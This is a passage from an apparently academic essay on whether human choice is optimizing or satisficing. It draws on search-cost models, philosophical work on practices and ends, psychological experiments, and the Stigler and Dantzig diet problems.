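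He satisficed, and the result shows a risk of doing so, since the belt worked in his imagined test but failed in practice. Klein and colleagues say that their model agrees with Simon's. Simon had left open how a person can expect to find a workable option without first making a long list. They answer that an experienced commander's first idea is usually a good one.

In these interviews, the officers described split-second decisions from memory, in some cases more than five years later. The researchers had to infer many of the alternatives, and they never formally checked whether two people would code the same story in the same way. An officer may also have compared options without being aware of it. But the interviewers asked first about deliberation and looked for other descriptions only when they couldn't get an account of it. They also chose difficult incidents, where one would expect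 the most comparing. The study is good evidence that experienced people under time pressure seldom compare options consciously, but much weaker evidence about people with more time, such as a tenant with three weeks to find a flat.

### Counting the cost of search

The drill buyer may have been optimizing after all, once his search time counted. Numbers make the idea exact.

Suppose the tenant can score any flat from 0 to 1, that every score is equally likely, and that each viewing costs her 0.02 on the same scale. She has found a flat with score r. The next flat has a probability of 1 − r of being better, and if it is better, it will be better by (1 − r)/2 on average. Another viewing is worth exactly what it costs when

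*(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02*

This gives 1 − r = 0.2, so r = 0.8. She should take the first flat that scores at least 0.8. One flat in five does, so she can expect to view five. The flat she takes will score 0.9 on average, and subtracting 0.10 for the five viewings leaves her 0.8.

A satisficer whose aspiration level happens to be 0.8 will take the same flat, after the same number of viewings, as an optimizer whose stopping threshold is 0.8, so no one could distinguish them from a record of their choices.

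The optimizer, however, needed to know the cost of a viewing and how the scores were distributed. If no flat in her price range scores above 0.5, and scores are spread evenly below that, the right threshold is about 0.36. Someone who holds out for 0.8 will keep viewing flats forever. Simon's satisficer avoids this because she lowers her aspiration level when she keeps failing to meet it. An optimizer can also learn as she searches, but she has to start with probabilities for what the market might be like, and the calculation is much harder.

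Simon had already worked through a version of this problem in an appendix about selling a house. The lowest price the seller should accept on any day is what he can expect to get by waiting and setting his later prices optimally. Suppose offers are evenly spread between 0 and 1, one arrives each day, waiting is free and he must sell by the third day. On the third day he takes whatever is offered, which averages 0.5, so his minimum on the second day should be 0.5. With that minimum, he can expect to get 0.625 if he waits past the first day, so that should be his minimum on the first day. His minimum falls from day to day just as a disappointed satisficer's would, so a falling standard doesn't show that someone is satisficing rather than optimizing.

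Simon observed that the seller needs virtually complete information about later offers to find these prices. A seller without it will start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations". Simon accepted that if people could measure the cost of finding more options, one could speak of an optimal amount of persistence, but he thought people generally don't know these costs.

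### Two reasons for stopping

*Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz 1992) draws a distinction that the search-cost argument leaves out. It treats satisficing and optimizing as different rules for when to stop searching. An optimizer stops because she believes that more searching isn't worth its cost, while a satisficer stops because what she has found is good enough. They may choose the same flat, but they need different information to decide when to stop.

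This difference in process can show up in behaviour if conditions change. If each viewing suddenly costs 0.08, the optimizer recalculates and lowers her threshold to 0.6 before she sees another flat. A satisficer who goes only by what she finds will keep to 0.8 until she has been disappointed a few times. People surely search in both ways. Schmidtz mentions the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one with at least 85 per cent of them. He bought the first house he saw, which had 85 per cent. Other people habitually hold out for the best.

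Schmidtz thinks satisficing is compatible with optimizing in life as a whole. A person has many goals, and time spent finding the best toothpaste is taken from the others, so settling for good enough in most things can be best overall. He calls the best result in one part of life a local optimum and the best for life as a whole a global optimum, and says that satisficing is "a big part of a global optimizer's daily routine".

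Michael Slote, another philosopher, makes a bolder claim about a man selling his house, in an example that Schmidtz quotes. The man accepts a good offer at once, although he could wait a few days for a higher one without cost or risk. Slote thinks this can be rational simply because the man is content with the price. Schmidtz replies that the story seems sensible because waiting is risky in real housing markets, and we can't rely on that intuition once the risk is removed. He also imagines a seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and finds both satisfactory, but prefers the larger. The seller can't choose the smaller offer on the grounds that it is satisfactory, because the larger one is satisfactory too.

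I think Schmidtz wins that exchange as far as rationality goes, but it has little bearing on whether people optimize. -- 

A seller can settle for the lower price whether or not he ought to.

*We Are Optimizers* argues that apparent satisficers are optimizing. In one of its cases, a philosopher on holiday on the Italian Riviera turns down a trip to Rome, although she would be happier there. In the paper's example, she has seven days left, a day on the Riviera is worth 10 units and a day in Rome 12, travelling takes a day, and the hassle takes away 2 units. Going to Rome is then worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 units, the same as staying. But these numbers are the paper's assumptions and don't come from her, so the example shows only that some function fits her choice.

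The paper also uses a loose definition of optimizing, in which choosers may set their own criteria for the best option and drop some if no option meets them all. This makes optimizing "only as demanding as we want it to be". By this definition, a satisficer who lowers her aspiration level is also an optimizer, so the claim that people optimize is nearly trivial.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out when to stop searching also takes time and information. If the tenant should search only as long as it is worthwhile, she should presumably work on the stopping problem only as long as that is worthwhile, and deciding how long that is becomes a further problem. This is the regress objection. In Schmidtz's version, finding the exact point at which to stop comparing toothpaste brands may take more effort than a better toothpaste is worth.

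One answer is that satisficers face the same regress. *We Are Optimizers* points out that a satisfactory option has to come from some set of options, and one can ask whether that set is satisfactory, and so on. In practice, people end the regress by taking things for granted. Someone dressing for a party considers the shoes she owns and doesn't deliberate about whether to consider others. The paper concludes that the final choice has to be the best of the options considered, but earlier choices about what to consider need only be good enough. This stops the regress but leaves much of Simon's view intact, because satisficing determines which options the optimizer sees.

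Another answer is that a rough stopping point will do. In the example of the flats, the best aspiration level leaves the tenant with 0.8 on average after costs. A level of 0.6 or 0.9 leaves her with 0.75, so even a large error loses her only 0.05. Schmidtz replies that looking for a tolerably good stopping point is itself satisficing, which seems right.

Resource rationality, introduced in the last section, offers a third way out. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the idea into a method called resource-rational analysis. The researcher specifies a problem and the mental procedures people could use on it, works out which procedure gives the best results after subtracting the time and effort it takes, and compares the behavior it would produce with what people do. Suppose that calculating the threshold of 0.8 takes the tenant effort equivalent to 0.06, while "take the first flat above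 0.6" takes none. The calculation leaves her with 0.74 and the rule of thumb with 0.75, so the rule of thumb is better.

The researcher makes this comparison. If the tenant had to make it, the regress would start again. She may have learned the rule from experience or from her parents, or evolution may have given her a tendency to stop at about the right point. Resource rationality therefore answers the regress objection by placing the optimizing outside the moment of choice. If it is correct, people's procedures are consistent with maximizing something, and learning or natural selection may have shaped those procedures to be so, but people needn't optimize while choosing.

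### Where people come close to the best, and where they don't

The best evidence that people optimize comes from perception and movement. Someone reaching for a cup in a dim room can use both what she sees and her memory of where she put it. If the two sources err independently and memory has four times the variance of sight, the most accurate estimate gives sight a weight of 0.8 and memory 0.2. *Failure of Intuition When Choosing Whether to Invest in a Single Goal* (Clarke and Hunt, 2016) cites several studies that found optimal or near-optimal behaviour in seeing and moving, and an argument that people control their movements to get the best outcome they can, given the uncertainty in their senses and muscles. Even if people's weights matched the best ones exactly, that wouldn't show that the brain tries out different weights and picks the best, because practice could have adjusted them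 gradually.

The fit is also far from universal. In 2018, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed research on perceptual decisions and collected many kinds of suboptimal performance, including badly weighted cues and poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy. They urged researchers to stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build detailed models of how people do these tasks.

Clarke and Hunt tested people on a simple choice between dividing their effort across two goals and giving up on one. In their throwing experiment, 12 students first made 144 beanbag throws each at hoops from six distances, to measure their accuracy. In a later session there were two hoops of each colour, one on either side. The student learned the colour, chose where to stand, and only then found out which hoop to aim for.

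A student standing midway between the two hoops has the same chance, p, of hitting either one. A student standing beside one hoop succeeds about half the time, because the target is equally likely to be the near hoop, which is almost impossible to miss, or the far one, which is nearly hopeless. So students should stand in the middle when p is above one half and beside one hoop when it is below. But as a group, they stood just as close to the middle when the hoops were far apart as when they were close together.

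In a second experiment, 12 people chose where to look before a small target appeared in one of two boxes. In a third, 12 people were given two numbers to memorize, one of which they would have to report. Most people in the memory task adjusted their strategy as the numbers got longer, but not enough. None of the 36 participants in the three experiments switched strategy at the right point, though one in the looking task came close. Participants generally did better than if they had stuck to one simple strategy, but worse than their measured abilities allowed.

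The participants could follow the logic. In a fourth experiment, 12 people chose a chair before learning which of two beanbags they would have to pick up from a table, and all of them moved to the side when the beanbags were out of reach from the middle. Misjudging their own skill doesn't explain the choices of participants in the other experiments, because they would then have switched cleanly at the wrong distance, and nobody did. They may have enjoyed a challenge more than a coin toss, which Clarke and Hunt can't exclude because they didn't pay people for accuracy. However, an earlier study of the looking task did pay for accuracy, and its four participants failed in the same way.

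### Whether a narrow task explains the difference

Flach, Feufel and colleagues (2017), in *Decisionmaking in practice*, point out that laboratory researchers typically give people a few fixed options and ask for the best one, which removes the need to work out what the problem is and what could be done about it. They think these earlier steps account for most of the difference between expert and novice doctors. Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, describe a banker with agonizing attacks of facial pain. A dentist replaced two fillings and a specialist did a root canal, but neither helped. A neurologist then recognized a nerve disorder within five minutes. With the diagnosis made, comparing treatments wasn't hard, and the drug the neurologist prescribed worked.

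The fire commanders and the studies of movement fit a pattern in which people optimize when a task is fixed and narrow and satisfice when it is open, but Clarke and Hunt's experiments don't. People chose badly in their throwing task, even though it had two hoops, one goal and an obvious measure of success, yet everybody chose well in the task with the chairs, which was no narrower. The explanation can't be that perception and movement are optimal while deliberate choices aren't, because people also chose badly in the looking task, which is about where to point one's eyes.

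The right choice was easier to see in the reaching task than in the throwing task. People can usually tell whether a beanbag is within reach, but a thrower has to compare an uncertain chance of success from the middle with an even chance from the side. Practice may also matter. People have reached for things all their lives and found out at once whether they succeeded, but the students made only 96 throws in the second session, at several distances, and luck decided many of them. A longer experiment that paid for accuracy and showed people their success rate from each position could test this.

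In a narrow task, researchers can work out what the best choice would have been. Clarke and Hunt could calculate where each student should have stood. Nobody could do the same for the commander on the overpass, whose best option was one he hadn't thought of. Klein later listed conditions that a problem must meet before anyone can optimize it.

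## Acting from practices, roles and newly made goals

Clarke and Hunt told their students to hit a hoop, and the commander on the overpass had to get the woman down. Much of life comes without such a clear task. If our tenant wants a good holiday, she has an end, but she can't use it to rank a week in Lisbon against a week in the Lake District until she decides what would make a holiday good this year. The lakes are better for rest, and Lisbon is better for seeing something new. Thinking about the lakes may also make her want rest.

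This is a deeper problem for optimization than the one Simon raised. His house seller knows he wants a high price but can't work out the best one. The tenant may have no fixed objective, and if so, she has nothing to optimize until she makes one.

### Deciding what to aim at

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what leads to our ends, not about the ends. In 1962 the philosopher Aurel Kolnai gave a paper the opposite title, "Deliberation Is of Ends". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle's account allows for deliberation about ends, because a thing can be "toward" an end in two ways. Some things help bring about an end that was already settled, as a cloak does by keeping off the cold. Others are themselves all or part of the end. A train ticket is a means to the tenant's holiday, while an afternoon of swimming is part of it. When she chooses the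 swimming, she is also deciding what sort of holiday she wants. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle thought that finding and specifying the end was partly an intellectual problem.

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, argues that people can reason about their ends by making them more definite, which he calls specification. Many philosophers have held that reasoning only finds means, and that the ends come from desires it can't change. But people don't usually take an end to cover every possible act, so someone whose end is useful work can narrow it to teaching in a school near her father without giving it up. She doesn't deduce the new end from the old one or adopt it as a means to the old one.

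Richardson expects the objection that people may be able to change their ends by thinking, but that this doesn't make the change rational. In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he answers that a person should specify an end in whatever way makes all her ends fit together best.

"Best fit" can be treated as an objective, with the possible versions of the end as the options and fit as the score, so that she is optimizing one level up. This requires the ends she is fitting together to stay the same while she compares, but Richardson says that a trained perception of the situation helps to make her aware of them. If she thinks of living near her father only when she sees a job advertised in his town, her standard has changed halfway through the comparison. A defender of optimization can reply that she cared about her father all along and the advertisement reminded her, and what she does is consistent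 with both accounts.

### Grietzer's argument from practices

Peli Grietzer, in the essay that The Gradient published as *After Orthogonality*, makes the boldest version of the claim, which is that rational people don't have goals. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A good life consists largely of activities that people carry out thoughtfully, such as mathematics, friendship and athletics.
2. The reasoning in these activities doesn't serve only some result outside them. If working on mathematics isn't the good of mathematics, it is hard to say what is.
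3. People don't do these things just for the sake of reasoning well, either. Gymnasts practise flips to get better at flips.
4. They aim to take part excellently in something open-ended, in which excellent acts tend to bring about more excellent acts.
5. In such an activity, there is no natural way to sort the things that matter in themselves from the things that matter for what they lead to.
6. A goal requires that sorting, because a goal is a result one can value separately from the acts that produce it.
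7. So people who act rationally in these activities aren't pursuing goals.

Grietzer calls such an activity a practice. It consists of actions, dispositions to act, resources for acting, and criteria for evaluating actions. Actions that score high on those criteria reliably, though not always, cause more high-scoring actions later.

His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who listed many qualities that good mathematics can have, such as elegant proofs, clear exposition and strong theorems. Tao observed that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with the others, and he tentatively conjectured that a single notion of quality underlies them all. He thought the best work belongs to a larger story, and that mathematicians have an undefinable sense that a piece of work is "on to something". He also thought that the standard for good work in a field should depend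 on the state of the field, and that mathematicians should keep debating and updating that standard.

Grietzer finds it artificial to split this into a goal (as many elegant proofs and strong theorems as possible) and a theory about how to reach it. If we learned that freedom reliably brings comfort, health and long life, someone looking for final goals would tend to conclude that freedom matters only as a means to those things. Grietzer would take the same discovery as evidence that freedom is worth caring about for itself, since it belongs to a whole whose parts support each other. Physicists argue this way when they defend quantum physics by pointing to the technology it made possible, without meaning that technology is all it is good for.

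Grietzer sums up the pattern as "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about kindness tries to promote it by acting kindly, and someone who cares about science tries to spread the truth by submitting research. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright for the claim that scientists who set out simply to maximize truth would predictably resort to things like fraud.

The pattern works only where doing x well leads to more x, and Grietzer admits that this can fail. In his example, a billionaire promises to give $100 billion to mathematics research if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. The long division would then do more for the future of mathematics than any theorem Lurie might prove, but it would still be poor mathematics.

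The argument depends heavily on the premise that a goal is a result one can value separately from the acts that produce it. But an ordinary utility function can assign a number to a whole course of events, acts included, so a heart-to-heart talk can count both for itself and for the friendship it deepens. Grietzer concedes in his notes that one can still describe people in practices as maximizing expected utility, with an unnatural-looking function. Although his own decision rule weakens his argument more, this concession weakens it only a little, because some utility function fits anything, even a brick.

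### A rule that still maximizes

Grietzer offers the rule as a first attempt at describing someone who values a quality such as kindness or honesty. Each possible act a gets a rating x(a) for how honest it is, say, and the person chooses the act with the highest total of

*g(x(a)) + h(expected honesty of all her later acts, given a)*

Both g and h have upper limits, and h has the lower one. Suppose g runs from 0 to 10 and h from 0 to 3. A reporter is applying for a job training other reporters, and teaching them honesty would keep her honest too.

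| What she does | Present act | Later acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the whole truth and probably misses the post | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Leaves out one unflattering detail and gets the post | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Forges a qualification and gets a more senior post | 2 | 3 | 5 |

She gives up a little honesty now for a lot more later, but no amount of later honesty can make up for the forgery. Without the limit on h, the senior post might add 20 instead of 3, and the forgery would score highest, at 22. So the rule does capture the difference between caring about honesty and wanting there to be as much of it as possible.

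It is also an optimization problem, because the reporter scores each option and takes the highest. If she carried out these steps, she would be an optimizer in process. Grietzer describes the reasoning in practices as seeking to "optimize aggregate action-scores" through high-scoring action. He says that the most excellent mathematics is, in ordinary circumstances, also the choice *among mathematical actions* that does the most for future mathematics, which is a maximum subject to a constraint. If he is right that people in practices have no final goals, they may still be optimizing, but their objective has to score the act itself as well as its results.

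Grietzer could reply that no mathematician computes this sum. That is surely true, but the rule only describes their choices from outside. Tao's remark that the standard should keep changing, which is also part of Grietzer's case, is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks people optimize. If each good piece of mathematics changes what mathematicians count as good, a mathematician might choose the best available project every year and still not have maximized any one thing over her career.

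Practices also leave some choices open that a broader objective could settle. When a mathematician has an evening free and a friend in trouble, neither mathematics nor friendship has a standard for ranking one against the other. Grietzer thinks how to divide scarce resources between practices is a fundamental question, at least for AI systems meant to support them. His best answer is to do it carefully, kindly, honestly and so on, which is decent advice but doesn't explain how the mathematician decides.

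### What a person like me does

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people act by completing a pattern, which doesn't require ranking options. A person takes in the situation, recalls whatever bears on it, and in effect asks herself what someone like her would do there. Her answer is the action she takes. The tenant might take the near flat, without scoring either one, because her father is ill and a daughter in her position would live close by.

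They model the person as an actor playing herself, with a network in the brain that works like a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next. In their example, Alice decides what to eat without ever assigning the apple a value. She sees an apple and a banana, recalls that she is hungry and likes apples, and the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. If the table holds an apple and a plate, she doesn't need to recall that plates are inedible, because the network has already learned that.

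Leibo and colleagues accept that people sometimes list their options, work out the consequences and pick the option with the highest expected value, but they treat this procedure as a norm that some communities teach and enforce. Journals reject an economist's paper if it breaks the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. Preferences can also come from completing a pattern. Someone who thinks "I am the kind of person who likes rock music" is drawing a conclusion from her past and her social circle. If she later moves on to electronic music, a theory in which preferences depend on memory and social circle can account for the change, but one that infers a single fixed utility function from her behaviour can't.

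Their most vivid evidence is a 2021 study of the Hadza, a people in Tanzania who hunt with bows. Expert bow makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design. When the researchers asked them to justify their designs, most made comments like "it is the Hadza way". Yet the bows work well enough to provide most of the meat the Hadza eat. An engineer could describe such a bow as the solution to an optimization problem, even if the maker never solved that problem.

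The study is good evidence against assuming that skilled work involves optimizing, but it doesn't rule out optimization elsewhere. Earlier generations may have kept the designs that shot better, which would make the bow a product of optimization. A maker can also compare two pieces of wood, and can weigh some trade-offs without knowing others.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory should be preferred because it is simpler, using one mechanism to explain what rational-choice theories explain with both a drive to maximize and a utility function that the theorist supplies. But the new theory requires the theorist to supply a culture, a set of memories and a way of retrieving them, which together leave at least as much room for adjustment. The paper reports no new experiment, and if the two kinds of theory do explain the same choices, recording more choices won't help us choose between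 them.

The formal model does differ from an optimizer in one substantive way. The network assigns probabilities to possible actions and then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so it doesn't search for the best action, or even the most likely one. Alice does search for a maximum when she recalls a memory, because the model retrieves the one that scores highest for similarity to her current situation.

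### An objective for choosing objectives

Someone who thinks people are optimizers can accept that their goals keep changing and say that they optimize when they choose their goals. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, works out a theory of this kind. He starts with a person who can pick any goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The value of the goal, V, is the reward she can expect, with later rewards counting for less. She doesn't know V, so she relies on an estimate, V̂. At every step she can compare what happens with what she expected:

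*surprise = reward now + γ × next estimate − current estimate*

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Gershman proposes that people choose goals for the total surprise they expect, discounted in the same way. When one adds the surprises up, each estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If her estimates stay fixed in the meantime, what remains is

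*appeal of a goal = V − V̂*

Take someone learning to juggle, and leave out the discounting, so that the value of a goal is just her chance of reaching it.

| Goal | True chance (V) | Her estimate (V̂) | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one ball going | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Keep three balls going | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Keep five balls going | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Keep seven balls going | 0 | 0 | 0 |

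She will choose three balls, because one offers her nothing new and seven are beyond her. As she practises, her estimate for three balls rises towards the truth and the appeal fades, so she moves on. The formula also explains why people who can choose their own goals don't all choose to lie on the sofa, which is easy to achieve but holds no surprises.

Gershman recognizes that people also return to things they already do well, so he adds some weight, α, on plain value. The appeal of a goal becomes *V − (1 − α)V̂*. With α at one quarter, three balls start at 0.45 and one ball at 0.25. But once the juggler's estimate for three balls has reached 0.6, their appeal falls to 0.15, and the formula favors one ball again. Perhaps a juggler finds three balls more rewarding than one, but then the rewards have to differ from goal to goal, and someone has to specify by how much.

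The formula is also hard to apply because the juggler doesn't know V, and if she did, her estimate would already equal it. She needs some other sign that she is about to do better than she expects, such as having improved this week. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred tasks at which they were getting better and avoided those that were too easy or too hard. These experiments are the most direct support for his theory, because they concern which goals people take up.

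Other findings fit more loosely. People often prefer a rising series of payments to a falling one, even when the rising series pays less in total. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests, which makes sense if optimists are averse to information. Pigeons, however, chose an option that gave them half as much food when coloured lights signalled early whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons' estimates were too low. His independent reason is that the delay before the food may blur their estimates, and their preference shows up mainly when the delay is long. Without such a reason, the theory could fit any behaviour, because one could label people pessimists or optimists according to whether they sought or avoided information.

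People can pursue a goal very efficiently, however odd it is. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, whom Guinness credited in 2014 with visiting 46,495 pubs. The goals people adopt inside games are a more common example. People also stick with goals that have stopped being promising, as one would expect if they settle on a goal first and then stop comparing it with others. Gershman admits that any two-level scheme like his can be rewritten with a single objective by counting the person's own state as part of her situation, so the mathematics can't establish that a person has many goals rather than one. But people's persistence with unpromising goals is at least some evidence about how they choose and pursue goals.

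### Pencils on a wall

Gershman's best illustration of making up a goal is children's play, for which he relies on *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023). In one experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum each did one task as a favour and another as play. One room had pencils stuck to the wall at three heights, the lowest within easy reach, the next needing a stretch and the highest a jump. It also had a cup of pencils on a low desk. Another room had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral of tape and coloured dots on the floor. The experimenter either asked the child to help her by fetching a pencil or the stickers, or suggested playing a game to get them.

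| Children who did it the harder way | When helping | When playing |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers (a detour, hopping and so on) | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Pencils (any pencil from the wall) | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Both tasks | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

The overall difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The pencil result alone is weaker evidence than Gershman implies. He reports that children told to play preferred to jump for a pencil, but Chu and Schulz counted taking any pencil from the wall as the harder way, even one that could be reached without jumping. The difference for pencils also wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10).

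Chu and Schulz conclude that children at play adopt a different utility function and then act efficiently by its standard. All 13 children who took a pencil from the wall while playing reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a harder way to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round it five times, and at one point put the stickers back in the box before setting off again. Chu and Schulz found a similar pattern in a search task. A ball might be in a single drawer or in one of twelve others, and children chose the needlessly long search more readily in play.

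This is clear evidence that young children don't always minimize effort and can make up a new objective on the spot. It's much less clear that a higher-level objective selected the new one. Nobody measured whether the children expected to improve at walking in spirals or were surprised by how well they did.

Leibo and colleagues' account could also explain these children's behavior. In an earlier experiment, Chu and Schulz showed 24 children pairs of characters doing the same job, one efficiently and one not, and asked which character was playing. Fourteen of the children picked the inefficient character all three times, and nine more did so twice. So children of about this age already associate play with doing things inefficiently. When an adult suggests a game, she tells them what kind of situation they are in, and they may simply do what children do when they play.

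### Telling a higher objective from none

An experimenter could test these explanations against each other with the same wall of pencils. She would first measure how often each child can get a pencil from each height, and find out how often the child expects to. Gershman's formula can then predict each child's choice before play begins. With little weight on plain value, the child should choose the height at which she will do better than she expects, and lose interest as her expectations catch up. If Leibo and colleagues are right, the choice should follow precedent. They define a person as sensitive to convention if changing the precedents in her memory would change what she does. So children who have just watched others take the lowest pencil should tend to do the same, whatever their own skill. Watching might also change what they expect of themselves, so the experimenter would have to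 check their expectations again afterwards.

A child who is a higher-level optimizer in process would also have to compare goals. She should take longer to start in a room that offers six possible games than in one that offers two, and she should pass over a dull game even if she notices it first. Chu and Schulz provided the spiral and the pencils for children to use, and most of the children who made things harder for themselves used them. These children may have picked the best game available or the first one they saw. Even a preference for tasks at which one is improving doesn't require comparing tasks. A child who leaves a game whenever she is bored or stuck will end up spending most of her time on games of middling difficulty.

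Tao's idea that the standard itself changes would be harder to test. A mathematician who ranked a set of recent papers and ranked them again ten years later might change her ranking without changing her standard, because she would have learned which papers led somewhere. Researchers would need to ask her at the start how she would rank each paper given different possible results, and then check whether she keeps to those rankings once the results are in. If she doesn't, either her standard has changed or she left something out when she first described it.

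## What is left out when an objective is written down

A mathematician who writes a rule today for ranking the papers of the next ten years will probably forget something. If a colleague or a computer later applies the rule without asking her, whatever she forgot won't count. Critics of optimization think something like this happens almost every time anyone writes down an objective.

### Why a written rule would omit something

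Their reasoning, which we can call the narrowing argument, takes five steps:

1. To find the best option, an optimizer needs a verdict on every option that the constraints allow.
2. When there are too many options to inspect, the verdicts have to come from a rule that someone wrote beforehand.
3. What people care about is open-ended, and they can't put all of it into words in advance.
4. So the rule omits some of what they care about.
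5. What the rule omits doesn't affect which option wins, except by luck.

The first step is close to a definition, since the best option has to be at least as good as each of the others. On the usual view of rational choice, as the philosophy paper *Optimization and Beyond* describes it, people ought to choose the best option, with the same proviso that one exists.

The second step doesn't apply to every choice. If the tenant is choosing between two flats, she can visit both and go by everything she notices, without writing anything down. But to choose from ten thousand on a website, she has to fill in a search form, which probably has no box for morning sun in the kitchen.

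The drill buyer illustrates the third step. He began with reviews and prices, then looked up the cost of a second battery, and later learned that some drills could use the same charger. In *Is choosing your favorite an optimization problem*, he reports that his preference function seemed to change while he was evaluating it. He may have started to care about chargers only then, or he may have cared all along without thinking of it. Either way, a rule he wrote before he started would have left chargers out.

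Gary Klein, who interviewed the fire commanders, set out what optimizing requires in a 2001 chapter, "The Fiction of Optimization". The chooser's goals have to be well defined and expressed in numbers, and her values and the situation can't change while she decides. Her only task has to be selecting among options. She also needs a complete set of options, a thorough comparison between them and accurate probabilities. Klein thinks that decisions outside controlled settings seldom meet these conditions. In *Sources of Power*, he describes the settings he studies as having ill-defined goals, missing or mistaken information and changing conditions. The commander on the overpass had to invent his options rather than select among them.

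People must meet these conditions to be sure of reaching the best option. A tenant who scores thirty flats unreliably and takes the one with the highest score is still optimizing, though she may not end up in the best flat. Klein's list is therefore a strong objection to the claim that people find the best option, but only a weak one to the claim that they look for it.

### The cheapest adequate diet

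In 1945 the economist George Stigler asked how cheaply a 154-pound man could eat for a year and stay adequately nourished. Bassi (1976) gives the daily allowances that Stigler used: 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein, 800 milligrams of calcium, 12 of iron, 5,000 units of vitamin A, 1.8 milligrams of thiamine, 2.7 of riboflavin, 18 of niacin and 75 of vitamin C. His options were combinations of 77 foods whose retail prices the US government had collected. The problem was to choose the quantities x so as to

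*minimize p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₇₇x₇₇*

*subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ,₇₇x₇₇ ≥ bᵢ for each nutrient i*

Here p is the price of a unit of food, a is how much of a nutrient that unit contains, and b is the allowance. No quantity can be negative.

Stigler knew of no direct way to solve this. He struck out any food that some mixture of the others beat in every respect, and experimented with those that were left. Collins (2012), in *The Stigler diet*, gives the quantities he arrived at:

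| Food | Amount a year | Cost at 1939 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | $13.33 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | $3.84 |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | $4.11 |
| Spinach | 23 lb | $1.85 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | $16.80 |
| Total | | $39.93 |

Two years later the mathematician George Dantzig wanted to test his new simplex method, which solves problems of this form by moving from one candidate solution to a better one until it can't improve. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls that nine clerks with desk calculators took a total of about 120 working days to find the exact answer. This diet cost $39.69, only 24 cents less than Stigler's, and contained beef liver instead of evaporated milk, according to Gass and Harris (2001) in *Stigler's diet problem*. A computer solved the problem in 12 minutes in 1953 and an ordinary PC needed less than a second by 2000, as INFORMS's *Updated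 Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) reports, but faster computers didn't help anyone decide what to include in the problem.

Stigler deliberately left taste, variety and the prestige of different foods out of his diets. The blog Conversable Economist quotes his remark that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Professional dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much as his because they allowed for these things. He thought it useful to separate the cost of physical needs from the cost of everything else, and it is, because someone who knows both figures can tell roughly what people pay for food they would want to eat.

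Other omissions were unintentional. Bassi's later list of allowances has sixteen entries instead of nine, and one of the additions is vitamin B12. Chemists first isolated B12 in 1948, so Stigler couldn't have included it in his constraints. Flour, cabbage, spinach and beans contain practically none, but the exact solution happened to include liver, which is rich in it.

### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and entered data on more than 500 foods. Diets left him hungry, so he wanted to maximize "the feeling of feeling full". He used the weight of each food minus its water content as a proxy for fullness. His wife, Anne, agreed to cook the meals the computer chose.

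| What the computer prescribed, among other things | What the Dantzigs did |
|---|---|
| 500 gallons of vinegar | Took vinegar off the list of foods |
| 200 bouillon cubes a day | Allowed at most three a day |
| Two pounds of bran a day | Put an upper limit on bran |
| Two pounds of blackstrap molasses a day | Gave up on the program |

Dantzig's program prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar partly because the data wrongly listed vinegar as containing no water. But a real dieter would have rejected 500 gallons of anything, even with the wrong data. Dantzig's objective was linear, so the last gallon added as much to his score as the first, and the program didn't limit how much a person could consume.

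Dantzig tried four of the bouillon cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Whoever drew up the requirements had relied on the reader to supply that limit, which a computer couldn't do. Adding limits one at a time raised another difficulty. When the Dantzigs restricted the bran, the program chose molasses as the next best option because its nutrients were much like those of bran.

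Each menu was the best available by the program's standard, but Dantzig and his wife immediately found it absurd by a standard they had never written down. Neither could easily have listed beforehand all the menus they would refuse, with their reasons.

### Objectives that people forget

Dantzig had a new problem and odd data. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, studied decisions that were familiar to the people making them. They asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing either a business school or a summer internship. The students then saw a master list of about thirty possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already listed in their own words.

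| Average number of objectives | School, first group (62 people) | School, second group (70) | Internship (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

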